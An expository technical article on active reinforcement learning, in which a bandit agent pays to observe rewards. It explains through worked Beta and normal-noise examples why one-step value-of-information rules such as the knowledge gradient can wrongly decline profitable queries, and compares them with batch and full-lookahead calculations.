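# Why one-step value-of-information rules misjudge when to pay for reward observations

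## Paying to see a reward, and four ways to value the observation

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns from numerical rewards which actions work well. The agent ordinarily sees the reward of every action it takes, but in active reinforcement learning it sees a reward only if it pays. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) define the problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent picks an action and decides whether to pay a fixed price c to observe that action's reward. This payment is called a query, and c is the query cost. The agent tries to maximize total reward minus total payments.

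The problem comes up wherever people have to produce the rewards. In a clinical trial, the rewards are patient outcomes, which take expensive medical tests to measure. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a trial of two treatments that are cheap to give but require doctors' evaluations costing £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the measured difference between the treatments is tiny. The researchers must decide whether to continue the trial, but standard methods for comparing treatments don't account for the £5,000.

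Unobserved rewards count towards the total, because a patient still recovers or fails to recover when nobody measures the outcome. The agent maximizes the sum of r − cq over all its steps, where r is the reward at a step and q is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it does not. The agent knows the number of steps, called the horizon H, in advance.

Krueger and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the reward arrives without delay, that the agent can ask only about its current action, and that the price never changes. Subtracting c from r also requires a common unit, which *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) criticizes as often impractical. A clinical trial, for example, would need an exchange rate between pounds and recoveries. That paper instead gives the agent a limited budget of observations, so the algorithm needs no exchange rate, but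 someone still has to decide how large the budget should be. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) keeps the price and derives an upper bound on what its algorithm spends on observing.

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among K options, or arms, each with its own unknown average reward. At c = 0 the paid version is an ordinary bandit. At a high enough c the agent should never query, and should pick whichever arm looked best at the outset. Krueger and colleagues point out that between those extremes, the best plan is to query for some number of steps and then stop for good. The agent learns nothing from a step without a query, so it reaches the next step with the same information and less time to use it, and paying is still not worthwhile. Once it stops querying, the agent commits, meaning that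 it takes the arm with the best current estimate until the horizon.

Paying also makes the problem harder, as measured by regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm plus, here, whatever it spends on queries. A good algorithm's worst-case regret grows as the square root of H in an ordinary bandit, but as H to the power 2/3 in the paid version. The difference comes from arms that are nearly equal, which take many observations to tell apart. In an ordinary bandit, each of those observations adds only the small gap between the arms to regret, while here each one adds at least c.

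### Beliefs as counts

To value an observation, the agent needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the unknown average rewards. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each query. For an arm that either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0), the belief is usually a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the agent's estimate of the arm's average reward. Each observed success adds 1 to a and each observed failure adds 1 to b, which is why *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) calls a and b "pseudo-counts".

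Under Beta(1, 1), every average between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the mean is 1/2. One success changes the distribution to Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3, and one failure changes it to Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3. As the counts grow, each new observation moves the mean less. For example, a success moves the mean of Beta(10, 10) from 1/2 to only 11/21, or about 0.524.

The agent's estimate after a query equals, on average over the possible results, its estimate before the query. From Beta(1, 1), the agent expects a success half the time. Its estimate rises to 2/3 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure, which averages to the original 1/2. Observing an arm therefore doesn't raise its estimated value on average, but it can improve the agent's choice, because the agent may keep the arm after a good result and drop it after a bad one. The value of information is the expected gain in reward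 from deciding after an observation instead of before it.

### The four calculations

Let m be the highest current estimate among the arms, and let g(n) be the amount by which the agent expects that highest estimate to rise after n observations of one particular arm. All four calculations use these quantities but differ in how much of the future they count.

The next-action rule counts only the action that follows the observation:

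query if g(1) > c

The knowledge gradient is g(1) itself, the expected rise in the best estimate from one observation. As a query rule it credits that rise to every step left after the query:

query if (H − 1) × g(1) > c

*On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) gives the same multiplier for problems without discounting and states the assumption behind it, that the current decision is the last opportunity to learn. Its version chooses which arm to pull in an ordinary bandit, where observing is free. Comparing the result with c adapts it to the paid problem. Both rules are one-step because they value a query as if no further query could follow.

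The batch value drops that assumption by taking a fixed number of observations together before committing:

query n times if (H − n) × g(n) > n × c

All three formulas omit the opportunity cost of observing an arm that looks worse than the best one. This cost is the difference between the two arms' estimates, and the agent has to add it to c for each observation.

Full lookahead plans over all later queries and actions. Let V(t, B) be the most the agent can expect to collect with t steps left and belief B:

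V(t, B) = the larger of t × m, and the best over all arms of [the arm's estimate − c + the expected value of V(t − 1, B′)]

Here B′ is the belief after the agent sees the result, and the t × m term is what the agent gets by committing immediately. The calculation works backwards from the horizon. With one step left, a query has no value because no action follows it. With two steps left, the comparison reduces to whether g(1) exceeds the query cost, so full lookahead, the knowledge gradient and the next-action rule all agree. With three or more steps left, they can disagree.

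The best batch never nets less than a single query, because a batch may have size one. Full lookahead never nets less than the best batch, because it can follow the batch plan and can also stop early if the first results make further queries unnecessary.

### One small example

Suppose a known arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and the agent's belief about a second arm is Beta(1, 1). The horizon is 100 steps and each query costs 1. The agent estimates a mean reward of 0.5 for both arms, so trying the second arm has no opportunity cost.

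The agent queries the unknown arm once. With probability 1/2 it sees a success, its estimate rises to 2/3, and it stays with that arm, gaining 1/6 per step over the known one. With probability 1/2 it sees a failure, returns to the known arm, and gains nothing. The expected gain per step is therefore g(1) = 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.

| Rule | Gain it counts | Price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action rule | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 1 | do not query |
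| Knowledge gradient × steps left | 99/12 = 8.25 | 1 | query |

An agent that never queries expects 100 × 0.5 = 50. An agent that queries once and then commits expects 0.5 on the first step, pays 1, and expects 99 × (0.5 + 1/12) = 57.75 from the rest, for a total of 57.25. An agent following the next-action rule forgoes those 7.25 units. Its belief doesn't change without a query, so it makes the same comparison of 0.083 with 1 at every later step and never queries. This remains true over longer horizons. Over a million steps, the query would add more than 83,000 units of reward, but the agent would still value it at 0.083.

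A batch of three observations gives g(3) = 0.1, which is worth 97 × 0.1 = 9.7 before costs and 6.7 after them, so at this price the batch is worth less than a single query. Perfect information, meaning exact knowledge of the unknown arm's average, would raise the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.625 per step. This is a gain of 12.5 over 100 steps, the most that any number of queries could add.

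The same figure limits how often it can make sense to query. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) studied a related problem with a single choice at the end. They proved that the best policy's expected number of observations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the price of an observation. Their argument carries over to repeated choices, and here it allows at most 12.5 queries on average.

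The knowledge gradient therefore gets this first decision right, while the next-action rule gets it badly wrong. Multiplying by the number of steps left fixes the most obvious defect of a one-step rule, but it keeps the assumption that learning ends after the next observation. Krueger and colleagues warn that greedy rules stop querying too early.

### Where the one-step idea comes from

The idea of valuing an observation by how much it improves a decision is older than reinforcement learning. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the definitions to Robert Schlaifer's work of 1959 and to Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decision theory. Krueger and colleagues take the "expected value of sample information" from that book and use it to state the ideal rule, which is to query when that value exceeds c. Ronald Howard's information value theory followed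 in 1966. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) treats the knowledge gradient as the same quantity applied to bandits.

None of this requires stopping at one observation, a restriction introduced to simplify computation. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; originally a 1991 conference paper) describes how builders of medical expert systems used the restriction. A diagnostic program should consider every possible sequence of tests, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. The builders therefore had the program value each test as if the doctor would act immediately after seeing the result.

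After getting the result, though, the program runs the same calculation again and may recommend another test. Heckerman and colleagues note that this procedure is inconsistent with its own assumptions, and that people had done little to measure the harm. But one early study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease found that the shortcut caused no significant loss of accuracy.

### Why optimism and Thompson sampling never query

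Ordinary bandits have well-tested exploration methods that would be convenient to reuse here. Optimism adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, larger for arms the agent has tried less, and picks the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws one random value for each arm from the agent's belief and picks the arm with the highest draw. Both work in an ordinary bandit because the agent sees the reward of whichever arm it picks without paying extra, so it learns about an uncertain arm just by trying it.

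Both methods fail completely when queries have a cost, as Schulze and Evans explain. Each method replaces the uncertain problem with one in which the rewards are known (the optimistic values or the random draw) and acts optimally in it. When the rewards are already known, a query adds a cost and provides no information. Suppose Thompson sampling draws 0.7 for the unknown arm in the example above. In the sampled problem, taking that arm is worth 0.7 without a query and 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 with one. Querying is worse by exactly c whatever the draw, so the agent never queries, its belief never changes, and it keeps choosing arms at random without learning from them.

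Random exploration does not solve the problem. Schulze and Evans consider a learner that estimates the value of each action directly from experience, treating "take this arm and query" and "take this arm and don't query" as separate actions. The querying version always scores lower, so the learner comes to avoid it. Deciding whether to pay requires a calculation that gives information a value. Once that decision is made separately, these methods can still help choose the arm, and Krueger and colleagues build their bandit algorithm this way.

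### The price of full lookahead

The full calculation soon becomes too large to run as arms are added. For K success-or-failure arms, a belief consists of 2K counts, each up to about H, so the number of belief states grows as H to the power 2K. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) gives an exact count for ordinary bandits that start from Beta(1, 1) beliefs. At a horizon of 100, its formula yields about 3.8 million evaluations for two arms, 1.1 billion for three and 15.6 trillion for five. Charging for observations doesn't make the problem meaningfully smaller, since the agent may query at every step.

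Krueger and colleagues call the exact solution "completely prohibitive in practice", which is too strong for two arms. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists its intractability among the field's myths. Its author solved the ordinary two-armed problem on a standard laptop or desktop in a few minutes for a horizon of about 1,000 and in a few days for about 4,000. Anyone with two treatments and a few hundred patients can probably compute the exact solution. The case for shortcuts rests on problems with more arms, rewards that take many values, or actions that lead from one situation to another.

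In ordinary bandits, the Gittins index avoids this growth. It gives each arm a score based only on that arm's record, and choosing the arm with the highest score is optimal when the horizon is infinite and later rewards count for less. No similar index can exist for paid observations, because the best arm to observe can depend on an arm the agent has no reason to observe.

Hay and colleagues show this with three options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option 3 has a known value. The agent can pay to learn the exact value of option 1 or option 2 before it chooses. If option 3 is worth 0, looking at option 1 raises the expected value of the choice by 0.25, while looking at option 2 doesn't raise it, since the agent would take option 2 either way. If option 3 is worth 1, looking at option 1 still adds 0.25, but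 looking at option 2 now adds 0.375, because the agent can take option 3 if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25.

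## When it takes two good results to change the choice

Suppose again that a known arm gives an average reward of 0.5, but the agent is slightly pessimistic about the unknown arm. The agent's belief about that arm is Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3, so the known arm looks better.

If the agent queries the unknown arm and sees a failure, its estimate for that arm falls to 1/4 and it stays with the known arm. If it sees a success, its belief becomes Beta(2, 2), with mean 1/2. That only ties the known arm, so switching gains nothing. The higher of the two arms' estimated means is 0.5 before the query and after either result, so g(1) = 0.

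In the previous example, multiplying by the number of steps left made the knowledge gradient work. Here the one-step benefit is zero, so multiplying it by H − 1 still gives zero, however large H is. An agent following either one-step rule therefore never queries, even if queries are free. Trying the unknown arm would give up 1/6 of a unit of expected reward, for a benefit that both rules calculate as zero. Yet under Beta(1, 2) there is a one in four chance that the unknown arm is the better one.

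### A plan with two queries

An agent that plans slightly further ahead queries the unknown arm once. It commits to the known arm if it observes a failure, but after a success it queries the unknown arm once more and then commits to whichever arm has the higher estimated reward.

| Results | Probability | Final estimate of the unknown arm | Gain per later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
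| Success, then failure | 1/6 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Success, then success | 1/6 | 3/5 | 1/10 |

The expected gain is 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60 for each of the H − 2 steps after the second query. Against this, the agent gives up 1/6 of a unit on the first step by taking the worse-looking arm. It gives up nothing on the second, since by then the arms are tied. It pays c once for certain and again with probability 1/3, so it spends 4c/3 on average:

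net value = (H − 2)/60 − 1/6 − 4c/3

With H = 1,000 and c = 1, the plan's expected net gain over never querying is 16.63 − 0.17 − 1.33, or about 15.1 units. An agent that never queries earns 500 units on average, while one that follows the plan earns about 515.1. The plan breaks even at H = 12 + 80c, which is 92 steps at a price of 1. Over 1,000 steps, it is worthwhile at any price below 12.35.

Five times in six, the plan loses money because the agent returns to the known arm after paying for one or two observations. One time in six, its expected gain is 0.1 on each of 998 steps, or almost 100 units, which more than covers the losses.

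The knowledge gradient would correctly choose to make the second query. After one success the arms are tied, and another observation raises the best estimate by 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 on average. Over 998 steps that is worth 49.9 units, so the agent would pay 1 for it. The first query is valuable only because it leads to this tie with probability 1/3, which gives the 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/60 in the formula. The knowledge gradient leaves out this value because it assumes no later queries, so the agent never makes the first query and never reaches the second.

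The example does not depend on an exact tie. Suppose H = 1,000 and c = 1 as before, and the knowledge gradient calculation subtracts the opportunity cost as well as the query cost. The agent then declines the first query whenever the known arm's reward is above about 0.497. The two-query plan is profitable until that reward reaches about 0.590, so the one-step rule rejects a profitable plan whenever the reward is between these two values.

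### What larger batches are worth

Perfect information about the unknown arm would add 1/24 per step, or about 41.7 units over 1,000 steps. The table compares this with the gain from fixed batches of n observations. The last column subtracts both the payments and the 1/6 of a unit of reward lost with each observation.

| Observations in the batch | Gain per later step, g(n) | Share of perfect information | Net value at H = 1,000, c = 1 |
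|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1/60 | 40% | 14.3 |
| 3 | 1/60 | 40% | 13.1 |
| 4 | 1/42 | 57% | 19.0 |
| 5 | 1/42 | 57% | 17.9 |
| 6 | 1/36 | 67% | 20.6 |
| 7 | 1/36 | 67% | 19.4 |

An odd-numbered observation never improves the agent's choice on its own. The unknown arm leads when its success count a is above its failure count b, trails when a is below b, and ties when they are equal. The counts start at a = 1 and b = 2, and each observation changes the difference between them by one. After an even number of observations, the difference is therefore odd, so one arm is strictly ahead. One more result can bring a tie or widen the gap, but it can't put the other arm in front, so the agent loses nothing by sticking with its choice. After an odd number of observations, the arms may be tied, and the next result would then break the tie.

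For even n, the gain is g(n) = 1/24 × n/(n + 3). At this horizon and price, the best batch has eight observations and nets about 20.7 units. The two-query plan nets 15.1 units, compared with 14.3 for a fixed batch of two, because the agent skips the second query after a failure.

These figures are easy to compute because a batch of n observations of one arm has only n + 1 possible success counts, so g(n) is a short sum. Krueger and colleagues write that, as far as they know, how to efficiently compute a several-step knowledge gradient for success-or-failure arms is an open question. The case of repeated observations of a single arm has been solved. In *Active Model Selection*, Madani, Lizotte and Greiner (2012) study the problem of flipping coins of unknown bias a fixed number of times and then choosing the best one. For each coin, their look-ahead algorithm finds the value of using all the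 remaining flips on that coin. Its running time is proportional to the number of coins times the number of flips.

In their textbook draft *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) call this pattern an S-curve, in which the first few observations add almost no value, then the value climbs and levels off. The slow start appears when one arm is already so far ahead that a single result can't overturn the lead. Powell and Ryzhov write that the S-curve always arises when an observation has only two outcomes, but that is too strong. In the earlier example, with a Beta(1, 1) arm against a known 0.5, the first observation is worth 1/12 per step and the second adds nothing.

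*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends calculating the value of one repeat of an experiment and then of two, and giving little weight to the one-observation score if the value rises. This quick check for a slow start is useful if it tests whether the second repeat adds more than the first. It catches the Beta(1, 2) case, where the value goes from 0 to 1/60, but misses a Beta(1, 3) arm against the same known 0.5. That arm needs three successes to take the lead, so one or two observations are worth zero.

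A rule that looks any fixed number of observations ahead can fail in the same way. A Beta(1, b) arm needs b successes before its estimate passes 0.5, so an agent that looks only b − 1 observations ahead finds no benefit in observing. Madani and colleagues prove a related result for their coins. For any fixed k, an algorithm that always plans optimally for the next k flips can have regret arbitrarily many times the optimal regret.

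### When the value is exactly zero

Edwards and colleagues give the general condition. The knowledge gradient of an arm is zero exactly when no possible single reward from that arm changes which arm leads, where reaching a tie doesn't count as a change. For the arm in front, this means that even the worst possible reward leaves its estimate at or above the runner-up's. For an arm behind, even the best possible reward leaves its estimate at or below the leader's. For a success-or-failure arm with counts a and b, where C is the best estimate among the other arms, the conditions are:

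arm in front: a/(a + b + 1) ≥ C

arm behind: (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) ≤ C

The condition requires rewards to have a limit in the relevant direction. If rewards can be arbitrarily large or small, as with normally distributed noise, the value may be tiny but is never exactly zero.

An arm can meet this condition even when the agent has never tried it. Suppose the known arm yields 0.9 and the belief about the other arm is Beta(1, 1). One success raises the estimate to only 2/3, so a single query is worth zero. Eight successes in a row would raise it to 0.9, and a ninth would put the arm ahead. An agent could query until it sees either a failure or the ninth success, and then commit to the better arm. At c = 1, that plan does better than never querying once the horizon passes about 3,800 steps.

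Sometimes every arm scores zero. Madani and colleagues start all their coins at Beta(1, 1). After one coin shows heads, its estimate is 2/3 and the others are still at 1/2. Tails on the leading coin would lower it to 1/2, and heads on any other coin would raise that one to 2/3. Either result would only create a tie, so a one-step rule gives every coin a value of zero, even if 39 flips remain. The researchers' greedy algorithm then flipped an arbitrary coin, regularly wasted flips, and did badly in their simulations. A much cruder algorithm flips one coin until it shows tails and then moves to the next. It doesn't calculate the value of information, but it came very close to the optimum in the problems small enough to solve exactly, with up to about ten coins and ten flips.

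A single observation can also have zero one-step value when a program buys training data. In *Budgeted Learning of Naïve-Bayes Classifiers*, Lizotte, Madani and Greiner (2012) let a learner buy individual measurements, such as one diagnostic test on one patient, before it produces a classifier. They wanted a classifier that makes few mistakes, but some single purchases don't change the expected number of mistakes. To let the greedy rule compare such purchases, they used the Gini index, a smoother measure of error that responds to small changes in the estimated probabilities. On a data set of poisonous and edible mushrooms, with a budget of 100, the greedy rule then beat buying measurements in strict rotation but lost to a rule that considered the whole remaining budget.

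Stopping when the knowledge gradient is zero is sometimes sensible. Powell and Ryzhov describe five medical treatments, one with 268 successes and 34 failures and the others far behind. The knowledge gradient is zero for every treatment. They point out that a treatment with 2 successes and 11 failures might just have been unlucky and could turn out best after several hundred more trials, but under the belief given by those counts, the chance that its true success rate exceeds the leader's estimate of 0.887 is less than one in a billion. Stopping there is sensible, while stopping at Beta(1, 2) against 0.5 loses 15 units or more. The knowledge gradient is zero in both cases, so an agent can't use it to distinguish them.

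Perfect information does distinguish them. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) proves that the knowledge gradient never exceeds expected improvement, which is the average amount by which an arm's true mean exceeds the current best estimate, counting any shortfall as zero. For an arm that is behind, this equals the value of perfect information. The proof relies on the fact that an agent does at least as well choosing after it learns the true mean as it does choosing after a single noisy reward, and it assumes that observing one arm reveals nothing about the others. In the Beta(1, 2) case, the knowledge gradient is 0 and expected improvement is 1/24. A large gap between the two is a warning that the one-step figure may be missing something. Expected improvement can't serve as a query rule, though, because it ignores how many observations the agent would have to buy.

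### Observing the wrong arm

So far the agent has had only one arm worth observing. With two unknown arms, observing a zero can also lead the agent to choose the wrong one. Suppose its beliefs about the arms are Beta(1, 2) and Beta(1, 3), with means 1/3 and 1/4. The Beta(1, 2) arm has the higher mean, and the agent is also less certain about it, so it seems the better arm both to use and to learn about. Edwards and colleagues say that such an arm dominates the other.

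The knowledge gradient ranks the two arms' information in the opposite order. A failure on the Beta(1, 2) arm lowers its estimate from 1/3 to 1/4, which only ties the other arm, so observing it scores zero. A success on the Beta(1, 3) arm raises its estimate from 1/4 to 2/5, which exceeds 1/3 by 1/15. A success has probability 1/4, so observing this arm scores 1/60.

In an ordinary bandit, the knowledge gradient policy adds an arm's current estimate to its information score times the number of later steps. The Beta(1, 2) arm gets 1/3 + 0. The Beta(1, 3) arm gets 1/4 plus 1/60 for each later step, so it scores higher when more than five later steps remain. Suppose the policy picks the Beta(1, 3) arm and it succeeds. Another failure would then only bring the two arms level at 1/3, so the information score of the arm that just succeeded is now zero, and the policy switches to the Beta(1, 2)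 arm if more than two later steps remain. The optimal policy in an ordinary success-or-failure bandit never leaves an arm immediately after a success.

Edwards and colleagues attribute the error to an asymmetry in how the knowledge gradient scores arms. It scores the leading arm by how far a failure would lower its estimate, and every other arm by how far a success would raise its estimate. When estimates are below 1/2, a success moves an estimate further than a failure does, so the trailing arms have an advantage. Edwards and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where successes are rare, as in online advertising, where most people don't click.

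In an ordinary bandit with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, it is a mistake to observe the dominated arm. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) shows that, for a given estimate, an arm offers a higher achievable payoff when the agent's belief rests on less evidence. Edwards and colleagues use a version of this result to show that the optimal policy never picks a dominated arm. But Madani and colleagues use the same two beliefs to show that observing the dominated arm can be right. If the agent has one flip left and collects no reward from it, it should flip the Beta(1, 3) coin, because no result from the other coin could change its choice.

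Paid queries fall between these two settings. If the agent can make at most two queries, the best plans starting with each arm both raise the final estimate by 1/40 per later step. Starting with the Beta(1, 2) arm takes 5/3 queries on average, because the agent needs a second query after a failure, which is the more likely result. Starting with the Beta(1, 3) arm takes only 5/4 queries on average but loses an extra 1/12 of a unit of reward. At any price above 0.2 per query, the agent should start with the Beta(1, 3) arm, even though it is dominated. The knowledge gradient's choice is clearly wrong when the price is zero or very low. At higher prices its choice can be right, although its calculation leaves out the second query.

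### Three corrected rules

Edwards and colleagues propose three ways to repair the knowledge gradient. The simplest forbids dominated arms and otherwise leaves the scores alone.

The positive knowledge gradient changes the score of the leading arm. It sets a threshold as far above the leader's estimate as the runner-up is below it, then measures how far a good result would take the leader past that threshold, rather than how far a bad result would take it below the runner-up. The Beta(1, 2) arm leads by 1/12, so its threshold is 5/12. A success has probability 1/3 and raises the arm's estimate to 1/2, which is 1/12 above the threshold. Its score is now 1/36, more than the Beta(1, 3) arm's 1/60.

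The third repair, the knowledge gradient index, scores each arm independently of the others. An arm's score is the highest fee per use at which the arm would still be worth trying if the agent had to make a final decision after one reward. This approximates the Gittins index and, like it, never favours a dominated arm.

Edwards and colleagues tested the rules on ordinary bandits with discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99. They measured the percentage of reward each rule lost compared with the optimal Gittins policy. They calculated this loss exactly for problems with two success-or-failure arms and estimated it for the others from 160,000 simulated runs per problem.

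With Beta(1, 1) beliefs and two arms, the positive knowledge gradient and forbidding dominated arms both improved on the original. With ten arms, all three performed almost identically. An agent with ten arms usually has one with an estimate above 1/2, so the situations that produce the error seldom come up.

Pessimistic beliefs made a much larger difference. The researchers fixed the discount factor at 0.98 and varied the starting belief from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 10). As beliefs became more pessimistic, the original knowledge gradient got worse until it did worse than a greedy policy, which always takes the arm with the best estimate. This happened with both two and ten arms. Forbidding dominated arms recovered much of the loss, and the positive knowledge gradient recovered more, which suggests that the asymmetry also distorts choices between arms when neither dominates the other. The index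 performed well throughout. With exponentially distributed rewards, which can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, the index again did best, narrowly ahead of the positive knowledge gradient.

All three repairs still assume that learning ends after the next observation. Edwards and colleagues found that as the discount factor rose, giving the future more weight, a larger share of the original rule's loss came from exploring too little, a problem that forbidding dominated arms doesn't fix. The index performed worse at high discount factors for the same reason.

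None of the repairs helps with the known arm at 0.5 and the Beta(1, 2) arm. The known arm isn't dominated, so forbidding dominated arms changes nothing. The positive knowledge gradient alters only the leader's score, and the leader here is the known arm, about which there is nothing to learn. The index does raise the unknown arm's score for uncertainty, but with L steps left after the next one, the highest acceptable fee is (1 + L/2)/(3 + L). That is 0.4995 when L is 999 and stays below 0.5 for every L. Under all three corrected rules, the agent takes the known arm at every step and never finds out whether the other one is better.

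## When rewards are so noisy that one observation barely moves the estimate

When rewards follow a normal distribution, the knowledge gradient is never exactly zero, unlike in the Beta(1, 2) case. But it can be so small that the agent declines to make the first query in a series that would earn hundreds of units in total.

One observation barely moves the estimate when a single reward is mostly noise. Powell and Ryzhov compare this to adding a new player to a team and looking only at whether the team wins.

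Suppose one arm is known to have a mean reward of 1. The agent's belief about a second arm's mean reward is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so there is a 16% chance that the second arm is better. Each reward from the second arm has normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. The horizon is 10,000 steps, and each query costs 1.

### The knowledge gradient for normal rewards

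The first of the calculation's three steps is to work out how far one observation is likely to move the agent's estimate. Let s be the standard deviation of the agent's belief about an arm and w the standard deviation of the noise. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is an average of the old estimate and the observed reward, weighted by their precisions, 1/s² and 1/w². The estimate therefore moves a fraction s²/(s² + w²) of the way towards the observed reward.

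Before it looks, the agent is uncertain about both the arm's average and the noise, so the reward it expects to see has variance s² + w². Multiplying the fraction by the square root of this variance gives the standard deviation of the change in the estimate:

u = s²/√(s² + w²)

In the example, u = 1/√26, or about 0.196. The agent's estimate will probably move by about a fifth of a unit, but it has to rise by a whole unit before the agent switches arms.

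The second step measures that gap in units of u. Let d be the difference between the arm's estimate and the best estimate among the other arms, and let z = −d/u. Here z is about −5.1, so the choice changes only if the estimate rises by more than 5.1 standard deviations. That would take a single reward above 26, which has a probability of about one in 5.9 million.

The third step averages the gain over all possible results. The agent gains nothing if the estimate rises by less than d, and gains the excess over d otherwise. The average is:

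g(1) = u × f(z), where f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The term u × φ(z) is the contribution of moves larger than d, and the term u × zΦ(z), which is negative, subtracts the gap d multiplied by the probability of such a move. The same formula applies to the leading arm, with d as its lead over the runner-up, because a normal distribution is as likely to produce a very bad result as a very good one.

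The function f falls quickly as the gap grows. It is 0.40 at z = 0, 0.083 at −1, 0.0085 at −2, 0.0004 at −3 and about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at −5.

When the noise is small, the formula gives sensible answers. Powell and Ryzhov work through five options with estimates of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The option at 24 scores 0.57, more than the 0.40 of the option at 26, because the agent is less certain about it (a standard deviation of 5 against 3). The option at 28 scores highest, at 0.75, because a bad result would make the agent switch to the option at 26. One observation nearly settles the value of any of these options, so a second would add little.

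### Twenty-five observations instead of one

For n observations of the same arm, the noise precision 1/w² becomes n/w². The standard deviation of the change in the estimate is then:

u(n) = s × √(n/(n + w²/s²))

The value of the batch is g(n) = u(n) × f(−d/u(n)). The agent's initial belief carries as much weight as w²/s² observations, or 25 in the example.

The table applies this to the example. Each observation costs 2 units because the agent pays 1 for the query and gives up 1 unit of expected reward by taking the worse-looking arm.

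| Observations, n | Gap in units of u(n) | Gain per later step, g(n) | Net value at H = 10,000, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 0.000000006 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 0.00096 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 2.27 | 0.0017 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.0064 | 43.7 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 0.0251 | 200.6 |
| 50 | 1.22 | 0.0435 | 333.1 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.0592 | 386.3 |
| 150 | 1.08 | 0.0661 | 350.7 |

A single query costs 1 unit and adds about 0.00006 units of reward over the next 9,999 steps. Both one-step rules reject it by a wide margin, and they would reject it even if trying the unknown arm meant giving up no reward. Yet any batch from six observations to well beyond 150 is profitable. The best fixed batch has about 95 observations and nets 386.7 units, though batches of 90 and 100 both come within half a unit of that.

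In the first example, multiplying the one-step gain by the number of steps left was enough to justify a query. Here the gain is tiny but not zero, so the same multiplication would eventually justify a query too, but only over a very long horizon. A batch of n observations breaks even at a horizon of n + 2n/g(n), which is about 326 million steps for a single observation and about 2,015 for a batch of 26.

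The one-step rule's decision also depends on how the rewards are grouped. Averaging 25 rewards with noise of 5 gives a figure with noise of 1. Suppose a clinic sold these averages as single observations, each taking 25 steps and costing 25 units. The agent would calculate a gain of 0.0251 on each of 9,975 steps, or about 251 units, against a total cost of 50, so it would buy. Making 25 separate queries provides the same information at the same cost, but the agent refuses because it evaluates each query as if it could not make the other 24.

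### The S-shaped value curve

*Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies what happens when later observations are worth more than earlier ones. With noisy rewards, the value of information follows the same S-curve as it did with successes and failures.

Powell and Ryzhov's textbook plots the curve for a belief with a standard deviation of 1.5, a gap of 5 and noise of 2.5. The formula gives a value of about 5 × 10⁻¹² for one observation, 0.000004 for five, 0.000026 for ten and 0.00011 for fifty. Perfect information would be worth 0.00017. The values are tiny because the gap is more than three times the standard deviation of the belief, so the arm is very unlikely to be the better one. An agent that gave up 5 units of reward and paid 1 for each observation would need a horizon of roughly 1.8 million steps before any batch was worthwhile.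 An S-shaped curve therefore makes the value of the first observation a poor guide to the value of the rest, but it is not in itself a reason to query.

Frazier and Powell show that the value is "eventually concave", meaning that once every arm has enough observations, each further one adds less than the one before. For one arm against a known rival, differentiating g(n) twice gives the point at which this begins:

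turning point = (w²/8s²) × [q − 1 + √((q − 1)² + 16q)], where q = d²/s²

In the main example, w²/s² is 25 and q is 1, so the turning point is 12.5. Each observation is more valuable than the one before it up to about the twelfth or thirteenth, and less valuable after that. Doubling the noise would quadruple the turning point to 50.

If the two arms have equal estimates, q is zero and so is the turning point, however large the noise. The slow start therefore requires a gap between the estimates as well as noise, although Powell and Ryzhov explain it by saying that a noisy observation contains too little information to change a decision. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove more broadly that when two uncertain arms have equal estimates, more observations of either arm never raise the value of observing the other.

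The formula also reveals an error in the textbook's contrasting example, which keeps the same belief and gap but reduces the noise to 1. The turning point is about 1.5 observations, and the second observation adds more than three times as much value as the first. The additions shrink only from the third onwards, although Powell and Ryzhov present this as a case where each observation adds less than the last. The slow start is easy to miss on a graph running from 1 to 50 observations, but it matters for a one-step rule, which uses only the value of the first observation.

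Comparing the value added by the first two observations works better as a test for normal rewards than for successes and failures, because this curve has only one turning point. If the second observation adds no more than the first, no later observation will. In the main example, the second observation adds over a thousand times as much as the first, so the test gives a clear warning. The same test failed to detect the later increase for the Beta(1, 3) arm, because its first two observations are both worth zero.

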